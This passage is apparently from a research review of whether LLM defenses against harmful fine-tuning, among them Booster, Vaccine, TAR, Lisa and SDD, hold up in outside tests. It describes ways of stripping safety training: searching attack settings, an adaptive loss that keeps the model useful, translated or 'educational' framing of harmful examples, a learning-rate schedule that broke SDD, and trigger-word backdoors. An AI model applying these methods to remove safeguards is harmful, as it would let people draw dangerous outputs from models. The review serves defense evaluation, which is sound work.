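Many papers report an average over several harmful ratios, but the results at each ratio are not necessarily independent repeats. In the Booster paper, Vaccine has a lower harmful score than RepNoise at all four ratios above zero, by 8.6, 3.8, 1.5 and 0.3 points. This does not necessarily amount to four independent wins.

Vaccine's four scores aren't independent if they all come from the same aligned model, and they almost certainly do. The disl group's instructions for its Vaccine code are to produce one aligned model, then fine-tune it with whatever harmful ratio and number of examples the user chooses. Reusing one aligned model makes sense for a provider, but if Vaccine's single alignment run went well by chance, all four scores benefit.

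Leaving prompts aside, m harmful ratios behave like m fine-tuning runs of one aligned model, so their average has variance

σ_A² + σ_T²/m.

If alignment and fine-tuning each contribute a standard deviation of 2.5 points (σ_A and σ_T), the total is 3.5. Averaging four columns that share one alignment run reduces it to 2.8, whereas averaging four independent runs would reduce it to 1.8. Using the same test questions in every column causes a similar problem, since an unlucky set affects all the columns.

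Sharing an aligned model can also help a comparison. Lisa and the SFT baseline use the same alignment method, so if they start from the same aligned model, random variation from the alignment run affects both and partly cancels in the difference between them. It doesn't cancel when either is compared with Booster, which has its own aligned model.

On GSM8K, Lisa's average harmful score is 10.4 and Booster's is 11.5. Huang and colleagues concede that Lisa is slightly better there, but the gap is too small to show this. It would be only 1.6 standard errors even if the four columns had independent prompts and training added no variation.

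A team could make the columns closer to real repeats by aligning a new model for each harmful ratio. For Booster, this would require three extra alignment runs, which would take about five and a half hours in total. Booster's average would then sample the randomness of alignment four times instead of once, but differences between columns would be harder to interpret.

### Errors in the classifier

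Enough prompts and training runs would remove the chance errors discussed so far, but not mistakes by the classifier that labels the answers, because those don't average out.

Let t be the true share of unsafe answers, m the share of unsafe answers that the classifier misses, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The expected harmful score, as a fraction, is

s = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f = f + t(1 − m − f).

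With the error rates that Huang and colleagues measured for their survey (m = 7.71% and f = 3.64%), this becomes s = 0.036 + 0.887t. If these rates were the same for every defense, the errors would shrink each gap by about 11% and leave the ranking unchanged.

The rates vary with the text, however. *Legilimens* (2024), a paper on content moderation, tested *BeaverDam-7B*, the moderation model released with BeaverTails, on several datasets. On ordinary BeaverTails answers, the model missed 8.1% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe ones. On an adversarial version of the same data, it missed 27.0% and wrongly flagged 2.9%. On two other datasets, it missed about half of the harmful examples.

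Defenses change how models write, so they could plausibly change the classifier's error rates too. Take a hypothetical case in which two defended models both answer 30% of prompts unsafely, but their writing differs enough that the classifier has its plain-data error rates on one model and its adversarial-data error rates on the other. Their expected harmful scores would be 30.9 and 23.9. This false gap of 7 points would be 3.5 standard errors on 1,000 prompts and 11 on 10,000, so a larger test set would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Nobody has measured the classifier's error rates separately for Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster.

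There is some evidence that labels are less reliable for the models that matter most in these comparisons. In *BeaverTails*, the paper's own classifier, GPT-4 and human annotators judged four models' answers to 140 harmful prompts, and they disagreed more about the two poorly aligned models than about the two safer ones. Models that have just been through harmful fine-tuning are probably more like the poorly aligned pair.

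Ordinary error bars omit this uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found typical standard errors in language-model evaluations to be 40 to 60% too small. If that held here, the true errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times the calculated ones, and a lead calculated as 3 standard errors would really be 1.2 to 1.8.

The direct way to check is for people to label a random sample of each defended model's answers, without knowing which defense produced them. The team could then estimate m and f separately for each defense and correct its score with

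t = (s − f) / (1 − m − f).

The formula needs error rates measured on the same dataset it is applied to. With the survey's rates, which come from another dataset, it would give a negative share of unsafe answers for every model in the Booster paper that was fine-tuned on clean user data.

Human labels have limits too, because annotators disagree. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, had three annotators judge each of 1,725 prompts and responses. Their agreement was 0.50 on whether a response was harmful and 0.72 on whether it was a refusal, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A count of refusals would therefore be easier to check by hand than a harmful score, though it would treat a harmless answer to a harmful question as a failure.

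## Do published rankings hold when outsiders test the defenses together?

Most of the scores so far come from teams that were proposing a defense of their own. In 2026, several other teams ran common tests, in which they attacked a range of defended models under the same conditions:

- Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, rebuilt seven defenses inside one toolkit and searched for the attack that does the most damage to each. The project began as a 2025 workshop paper called SafeTuneBed.
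- Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, attacked six defenses, mostly using the code or checkpoints that the designers had released.
- Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, downloaded three defended checkpoints and measured how well they answered questions about hazardous biology during an attack.
- Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, reran a number of attacks and defenses on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters as part of a survey.
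- Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, applied Safe LoRA to models fine-tuned on harmless data.

None of these teams was promoting a new defense of its own, but not all of them were neutral. Hossain's co-authors include designers of two of the tested defenses, and Zloczower's team was presenting a new attack, which looks better the more defenses it breaks.

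### When does a bad result refute a defense?

Suppose a paper claims that its defended model's harmful score stays below h under every attack in a set A. If an outside team runs an attack from A on a faithful copy of the model and the score exceeds h, the claim has failed to reproduce. If the team's attack is outside A, a score above h doesn't contradict the claim.

Papers rarely state A explicitly, so readers have to infer it from what the attacker is assumed to control. With Vaccine, Lisa and Booster, the attacker controls only the user data, because the provider runs the training. RepNoise and TAR are meant to protect downloadable weights, so the attacker controls the whole training process. An attack with an unusually high learning rate is therefore a fair test of TAR's claim but not Booster's.

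Qi and colleagues tested the original claim about RepNoise by rerunning the designers' own attacks with the data shuffled. Most of the 2026 results are harder to classify because the attack, the base model and the code all changed at once. A failure under a changed threat model is still useful to someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights, but it doesn't show that the defense's designers reported a wrong number.

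### Searching for the worst attack

Hossain and colleagues applied their seven defenses to Llama-3-8B, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-8B, producing 21 defended models. They ran nine attacks on each model. Six attacks train the model on harmful examples; one of these translates the examples into French, and another adds a phrase that presents each request as educational. Two others train the model on harmless text, and one disturbs its internal representations without changing its weights.

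For eight of the nine attacks, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings on each model, for a total of about 6,700 runs. Learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, with up to 1,024 updates. From each set of 40, the team discarded runs in which the model lost more than 10% of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and kept the remaining run with the highest StrongREJECT score.

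Almost none of the defenses withstood the malicious attacks. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages 0.85 across those attacks. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD all score within 0.04 of the undefended average on that model and on Qwen3-8B. TAR lowers the average to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and has no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine still score at least 0.70 on the Llama models. They also reduce those models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from around 0.4 to between 0.07 and 0.09, which is no better than guessing.

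Judging a defense by the worst of 40 runs is appropriate when the attacker has the weights, but it is a very severe test for a defense meant for providers. If 5% of the settings break a defense, a random search over 40 settings will find at least one of them 87% of the time, and the automatic search probably does better than random.

The attacks are also much heavier than those Huang and colleagues used in the Booster paper. The search allows up to about 16,000 exposures to harmful examples, compared with 2,000 in their default attack, and learning rates up to 100 times as high. In their tests, Booster's harmful score had already reached 50.9 with only 5,000 exposures, so its collapse here agrees with their results.

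### Are the rebuilt defenses faithful?

Hossain and colleagues tested each rebuilt defense before using it, which few papers do for their baselines. The checks vary a good deal in strength:

| Defense | What it does | Departure from the original | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | limits what one harmful training step can teach | none mentioned | StrongREJECT after an attack on Llama-2-7B: 0.18 without, 0.03 with |
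| T-Vaccine | disturbs selected layers during alignment | none mentioned, mostly copied code | harmful score 7%, against 14.97% in the original paper |
| TAR | simulates long attacks during alignment | none mentioned, copied code | average over five attacks: 0.760 without, 0.717 with |
| CRL | groups the representations of harmful prompts together | none mentioned | success of a prompt-based attack: 15% without, 5% with |
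| CTRL | rewrites training data into more predictable text | 5 passes instead of 50 | StrongREJECT after an attack: 0.58 without, 0.37 with |
| SDD | trains irrelevant answers to harmful prompts, so that an attack ruins the model | learning rate 40 times as high | similar to the original, not an exact match |
| RSN-Tune | retrains neurons that respond to harmful prompts | none mentioned | no measurable benefit |

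In the Booster check, the rebuilt version protects against a mild attack, so a serious bug is unlikely. The CRL check is less relevant because it uses adversarial prompts and no fine-tuning.

RSN-Tune is the clearest candidate for a failed reproduction. Its designers meant it to preserve safety during harmless fine-tuning, but the team found no benefit in that setting, even when they ran the designers' own code. Neither a faulty reimplementation nor a stronger attacker explains this result, although the choice of model or settings might.

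CTRL's collapse on MMLU-Pro is probably due to its data or the training settings, since ordinary training on the same data without CTRL's rewriting produced an equally poor model. T-Vaccine also collapsed on MMLU-Pro, but its designers measured usefulness only after the user's fine-tuning. By that measure the rebuilt version does well, with a finetune accuracy of 91.2% in the check on Llama-2-7B. The team's Llama-3 models fail at general questions before any user fine-tunes them, often by copying an example from the prompt. Finetune accuracy on one narrow task could easily miss this kind of damage.

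The 10% limit on lost accuracy also means little for these two defenses. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so a model that scores 0.08 gets about 45 right, and an attack exceeds the limit if the model then gets five fewer right.

### What tuning did for Booster

The seven defenses ran at roughly their published settings, while each attack got 40 trials. Hossain and colleagues recognised this imbalance and ran a second experiment on the same three base models, in which they tuned two of the defenses. They also added a weakened attack, limited to 64 updates on data that is 2% harmful. With 16 examples per update, this attack trains the model on only about 20 harmful examples.

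The experiment had three steps:

1. A 40-trial search found the most damaging version of the weakened attack on the undefended model.
2. A 30-trial search looked for the defense settings that held up best against that attack.
3. New searches attacked the tuned model with both the weak and the strong attack.

The third step matters because a defense tuned against one fixed attack might fail against a slightly different one.

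Under the weakened attack, the StrongREJECT score for Booster on Qwen3-8B falls from 0.56 to 0.07. The 0.56 is most likely Booster's score at its default settings, since the sentence reporting it is about the benefit of tuning and the accompanying chart compares default with tuned settings. The wording could also mean that 0.56 is the undefended model's score. If the first reading is right, Booster at its defaults was close to useless on Qwen3-8B even against a mild attack, and a hyperparameter search that most teams could run made it work. Anyone who used Booster as an untuned baseline on this model would then have concluded that it fails.

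The gain was smaller elsewhere, with Booster's score on Llama-3-8B falling from 0.56 to 0.41. Tuning also reduced the damage to general ability in five of six cases. Tuning didn't help against the strong attack, where every version of both defenses scored at least 0.82.

The search varied twelve settings, including Booster's two main parameters, and allowed only one or two passes over the alignment data, where Huang and colleagues had used 20. The tuned Booster is therefore quite different from the published recipe, and the result doesn't show which change helped.

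### Three versions of TAR

The second tuned defense, TAR-V, fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct under the weakened attack. TAR-V is a reimplementation of TAR from the T-Vaccine codebase. The original TAR simulates an attack of 64 updates with AdamW at each alignment step. TAR-V simulates a single update with plain gradient descent, which takes less compute and makes it more like Booster. Anyone who takes a TAR baseline from the T-Vaccine code is testing this simpler method, so a poor score would be weak evidence about the original.

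Hossain and colleagues therefore have three sets of results for TAR: one for TAR-V, one for their copy of the original code, and one for the checkpoint that Tamirisa and colleagues released. The released checkpoint looks the most resistant. After the malicious attacks it still refuses 38% of harmful prompts, compared with 10% for the undefended model. It is also much less capable, with an MMLU-Pro accuracy of 0.18 against about 0.45.

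Dahlgren and Muhamed tested a released TAR checkpoint too, along with checkpoints of LAT and RR, which alter or disrupt the model's internal representations. They fine-tuned each model for 500 updates on biology texts and tested it every 100 updates. Their measure combines safety S(t), the share of hazardous-biology questions the model gets wrong after t updates, with capability C(t), its average accuracy on three general tests:

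TRI = ∫ S(t) × C(t) dt.

The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they must be averages over the attack. Higher is better.

| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defense | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with RR | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

Only TAR's last place is clear. The undefended reference model is Llama 3.1, while the defended models derive from Llama 3. Halving the batch size changed the reference model's score by 0.022, which is more than the gap between LAT and no defense and about the same as the gap between RR and no defense. Each test had only 100 questions.

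TAR's TRI is lower than a model would get by guessing if every question had four options. Such a model would have a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.25, giving a TRI of about 0.19. TAR's average safety of 0.917 means that it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from a model that merely lacked the knowledge and guessed.

Answer format is a likely cause. Hossain and colleagues found that their TAR checkpoint gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses to MMLU-Pro, and a more lenient grader raised its accuracy from 18% to 24%. TAR did lose some ability, but its apparent safety in the Dahlgren and Muhamed test may come partly from answers the scoring program couldn't read.

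The test also measures knowledge, whereas Hossain and colleagues treat LAT and RR as ways to make refusals robust. A model could refuse every dangerous request and still answer multiple-choice biology questions correctly, so a middling TRI is not evidence that either defense failed at its original purpose.

### Is the order stable across models?

Zloczower and colleagues have the best evidence on this question, because they put most of their defenses on several base models. Their attack adds a second goal to harmful fine-tuning. If L_h is the loss on harmful answers and L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks, the attacker minimises

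L_h + λL_c.

Some defenses let harmful training succeed but ruin the model in the process, and the second term steers the attack away from this damage. The team says the term also helps the attack leave the region around the released weights where other defenses block progress.

The table shows how much the share of harmful answers rose during this attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each value is an average over three attack seeds. CTRAP and SDD are designed to make the attacked model useless, while VAA gives extra protection to the alignment examples that a model forgets most easily.

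| Defense | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 0.200 | 0.307 | 0.416 |
| CTRAP | 0.229 | 0.324 | 0.375 |
| Vaccine | 0.701 | 0.500 | 0.707 |
| SDD | 0.705 | 0.691 | 0.693 |
| VAA | 0.707 | 0.239 | 0.705 |

The sixth defense, Unlearn-Smooth, was available only as one released checkpoint, whose score rose by 0.738.

Zloczower and colleagues conclude that their attack defeats every defense, but the defenses don't fail equally. Booster and CTRAP allow a much smaller rise than Vaccine and SDD on all three models. The order within each pair is unstable. Booster does better than CTRAP on Llama-2-7B and worse on Llama-3.1-8B, both times by more than the variation between attack seeds would explain. But each defense was trained only once per model, so variation between alignment runs could explain the reversal.

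VAA ranks last on Llama-2-7B and first on Qwen3-8B, but its Qwen3-8B scores vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.285. For example, two runs near 0.07 and one near 0.57 would produce the published mean and standard deviation. A single run could have put VAA either far ahead of Booster or well behind it.

The table also shows changes from each defended model's own starting point, so a model that was already fairly harmful before the attack had less room to get worse. It has no row for an undefended model, so readers can't tell how much protection Booster's 0.200 represents.

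A later revision of the paper adds the undefended reference. It reports 72 attacks on defended models (six defenses, four base models and three learning rates), each running for up to 3,375 updates on purely harmful data. This design is better suited to showing how much training it takes to break each defense. But every run uses the same seed and data order, which is risky because data order strongly affected RepNoise.

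The defenses in the revision weren't treated equally either. Zloczower and colleagues chose the settings for Vaccine, VAA, SDD and Unlearn-Smooth in earlier searches, but mention no such search for Booster and CTRAP. They also adapted Unlearn-Smooth, which was designed to remove hazardous knowledge, to preserve a model's refusals. A low ranking for Unlearn-Smooth could therefore reflect the change of task.

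### How new is the adaptive attack?

Zloczower and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations assumed an attacker who cares only about the harmful loss. This is a fair description of the attacks in the RepNoise paper. It fits the Georgia Tech experiments less well, because their user data mixes harmful examples with an ordinary task. The average loss in such an attack is

p L_h + (1 − p) L_task.

Dividing by p, which doesn't change where the minimum lies, gives

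L_h + ((1 − p)/p) L_task.

This is the adaptive objective with λ = (1 − p)/p, which is 9 at the usual p = 0.1, and with one narrow task in place of general ability. Booster and Vaccine had therefore already been tested against a similar objective, though with far less harmful data. Their failure may be due more to the amount of data and the attacker's control over training than to the added term.

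For SDD, the new test is closer to the original claim, because SDD is meant to stop malicious fine-tuning from producing a useful model, and attackers could easily add ordinary data. Zloczower and colleagues also broke SDD without adding ordinary data, by starting with a very high learning rate and then lowering it. The harmful share rose by between 0.64 and 0.71, while average scores on general tests fell by at most 0.08.

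### The provider's setting on smaller models

The survey by Li and colleagues contains one experiment close to the setting that Lisa's designers had in mind. The team mixed 200 harmful BeaverTails examples into 2,000 training examples for SST2, so p is again 0.1, and trained for 20 passes. Its results can be set beside the two earlier ones:

| Source | Model | HS, SFT | HS, Lisa | Lisa's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
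| Lisa paper | Llama2-7B | 51.6 | 40.2 | 11.4 |
| Booster paper | Llama2-7B | 33.7 | 23.7 | 10.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 89.0 | 78.5 | 10.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 90.0 | 77.5 | 12.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 88.5 | 79.5 | 9.0 |

Lisa's lead stays at around ten points, even though the undefended scores range from 34 to 90. This is the best outside support for any of the provider-side defenses, but a ten-point lead doesn't make a model safe when it can still answer nearly 80% of harmful questions unsafely.

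All three undefended models have a finetune accuracy of exactly 53.0% on SST2, a task with two possible answers. A model that gave the same answer to every sentence would score about the same, while Llama2-7B reached 93% in the Booster paper. Either the models did not learn the task during fine-tuning or the program misread their answers, so the harmful scores may not describe a normally trained model.

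The team tested SaLoRA by mixing 250 harmful pairs into 5,000 training examples. Compared with plain LoRA, SaLoRA reduced the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse from 96% to 84% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 94% to 88% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The benefit is small, but a working version of SaLoRA seems able to beat plain LoRA, so the GuardSpace team's finding that it did worse than the baseline looks more like a problem with their setup.

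Vaccine and RepNoise also appear in the survey, but against attacks that plant a hidden trigger in a text classifier rather than against harmful fine-tuning. One of these attacks, which involves no training, calculates a direct change to a few weight matrices so that a trigger word makes the model choose a particular label. On Llama-3.2-1B and SST2, this attack succeeds 21% of the time without a defense, 40% with Vaccine and 4.5% with RepNoise. Across six combinations of model and task, RepNoise does better in three, Vaccine in two, and they tie in one. Several of the undefended models classify little better than chance, so these success rates are calculated on sentences they may have classified correctly by luck. Li and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of whether the defenses transfer to another kind of attack, so its results don't show a failure to reproduce Vaccine.

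The survey's other comparison is between Safe LoRA and Antidote, which both try to repair a model after an attacker has trained it to obey harmful requests that begin with a Shakespearean quotation. Safe LoRA lowers the attack's success rate on four of five models. Antidote lowers it on only one, though by 40 points, and raises it from 64% to 98% on Llama-3.2-3B.

Those figures come from 50 prompts, and the attack's success rate varied widely between experiments. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before any repair, the attack succeeded 56% of the time in one of the survey's experiments, 8% in another and 4% in a third, though the first may have used different training settings. A repair method's apparent benefit therefore depends heavily on which attacked model it starts from.

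### Safe LoRA and broken answers

Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the Safe LoRA and SaLoRA papers used different layers, ranks, learning rates, numbers of training passes, test questions and judges, so readers can't rank the two methods from the published scores. They propose choosing the training settings by accuracy on the user's task, as a practitioner would, and only then comparing safety.

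They adapted the official Safe LoRA code and fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless datasets, using four LoRA configurations for each pair of model and dataset, or 80 runs per method. They tested the models after each of five passes on up to 1,840 unsafe prompts. With ordinary LoRA, the models generally became more harmful in the first two passes and then recovered. By the end, both 8B models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Accuracy was also usually highest at the end, so most people would use that version.

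The number of training passes matters for any repair method. A team that stopped after one pass would leave a lot of harm for Safe LoRA to remove, whereas a team that trained for five might leave almost none. Both teams could report their results honestly and reach opposite conclusions about whether the method is worth using.

After training on multiple-choice questions, a Qwen model answered many safety prompts with a single character. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier serving as a judge, created another problem by marking many of these replies as unsafe. Safe LoRA undoes part of the fine-tuning, so it could improve the safety score just by restoring full sentences. Vishnubhotla and colleagues use Safe LoRA to illustrate how such measurement problems can change whether a defense appears to work. But they fine-tuned only on harmless data, so their study doesn't test claims about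 how Safe LoRA handles harmful examples.

### Where the tests agree

The next table collects the comparisons for which there is more than one source.

| Comparison | Evidence | Do the sources agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Booster and Vaccine | Booster is safer in its own paper (8.3 against 28.3 on SST2). Harm also rises less for Booster on all three models in the test by Zloczower and colleagues. | yes |
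| Booster and SDD | Harm rises less for Booster on three models in the test by Zloczower and colleagues. Both are close to no defense in the test by Hossain and colleagues. | the order disappears under a stronger attack |
| TAR against LAT and RR | TAR refuses most after attacks in the test by Hossain and colleagues. It comes last in the test by Dahlgren and Muhamed, whose score also counts capability. | on the trade-off, but not on the rank |
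| Lisa and no defense | Lisa leads by about ten points in two papers from its own group and in the survey by Li and colleagues. | yes |
| SaLoRA and no defense | It helps a little in the survey by Li and colleagues, helps on one of two models in the *CSULoRA* experiments, and did worse than plain LoRA for the GuardSpace team. | no |
| Vaccine and RepNoise | Each design team ranks its own method first. The survey by Li and colleagues has mixed results against direct weight changes. | no |

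Booster's lead over Vaccine is the most reassuring entry because it holds with a different attack, a different classifier and newer models. The two sources aren't fully independent, since Zloczower and colleagues mostly used the designers' code. But the code for both methods comes from the same group, so an error in reimplementing only one of them is less likely.

The dispute over Vaccine and RepNoise remains open because none of the five teams ran both methods against harmful fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues write that their attack covers RepNoise as well as Vaccine, but RepNoise isn't among the six defenses they tested. The toolkit by Hossain and colleagues accepts new defenses, so someone could add the original code for both, tune each with the same number of trials, and attack each once as a customer and once as someone who holds the weights.
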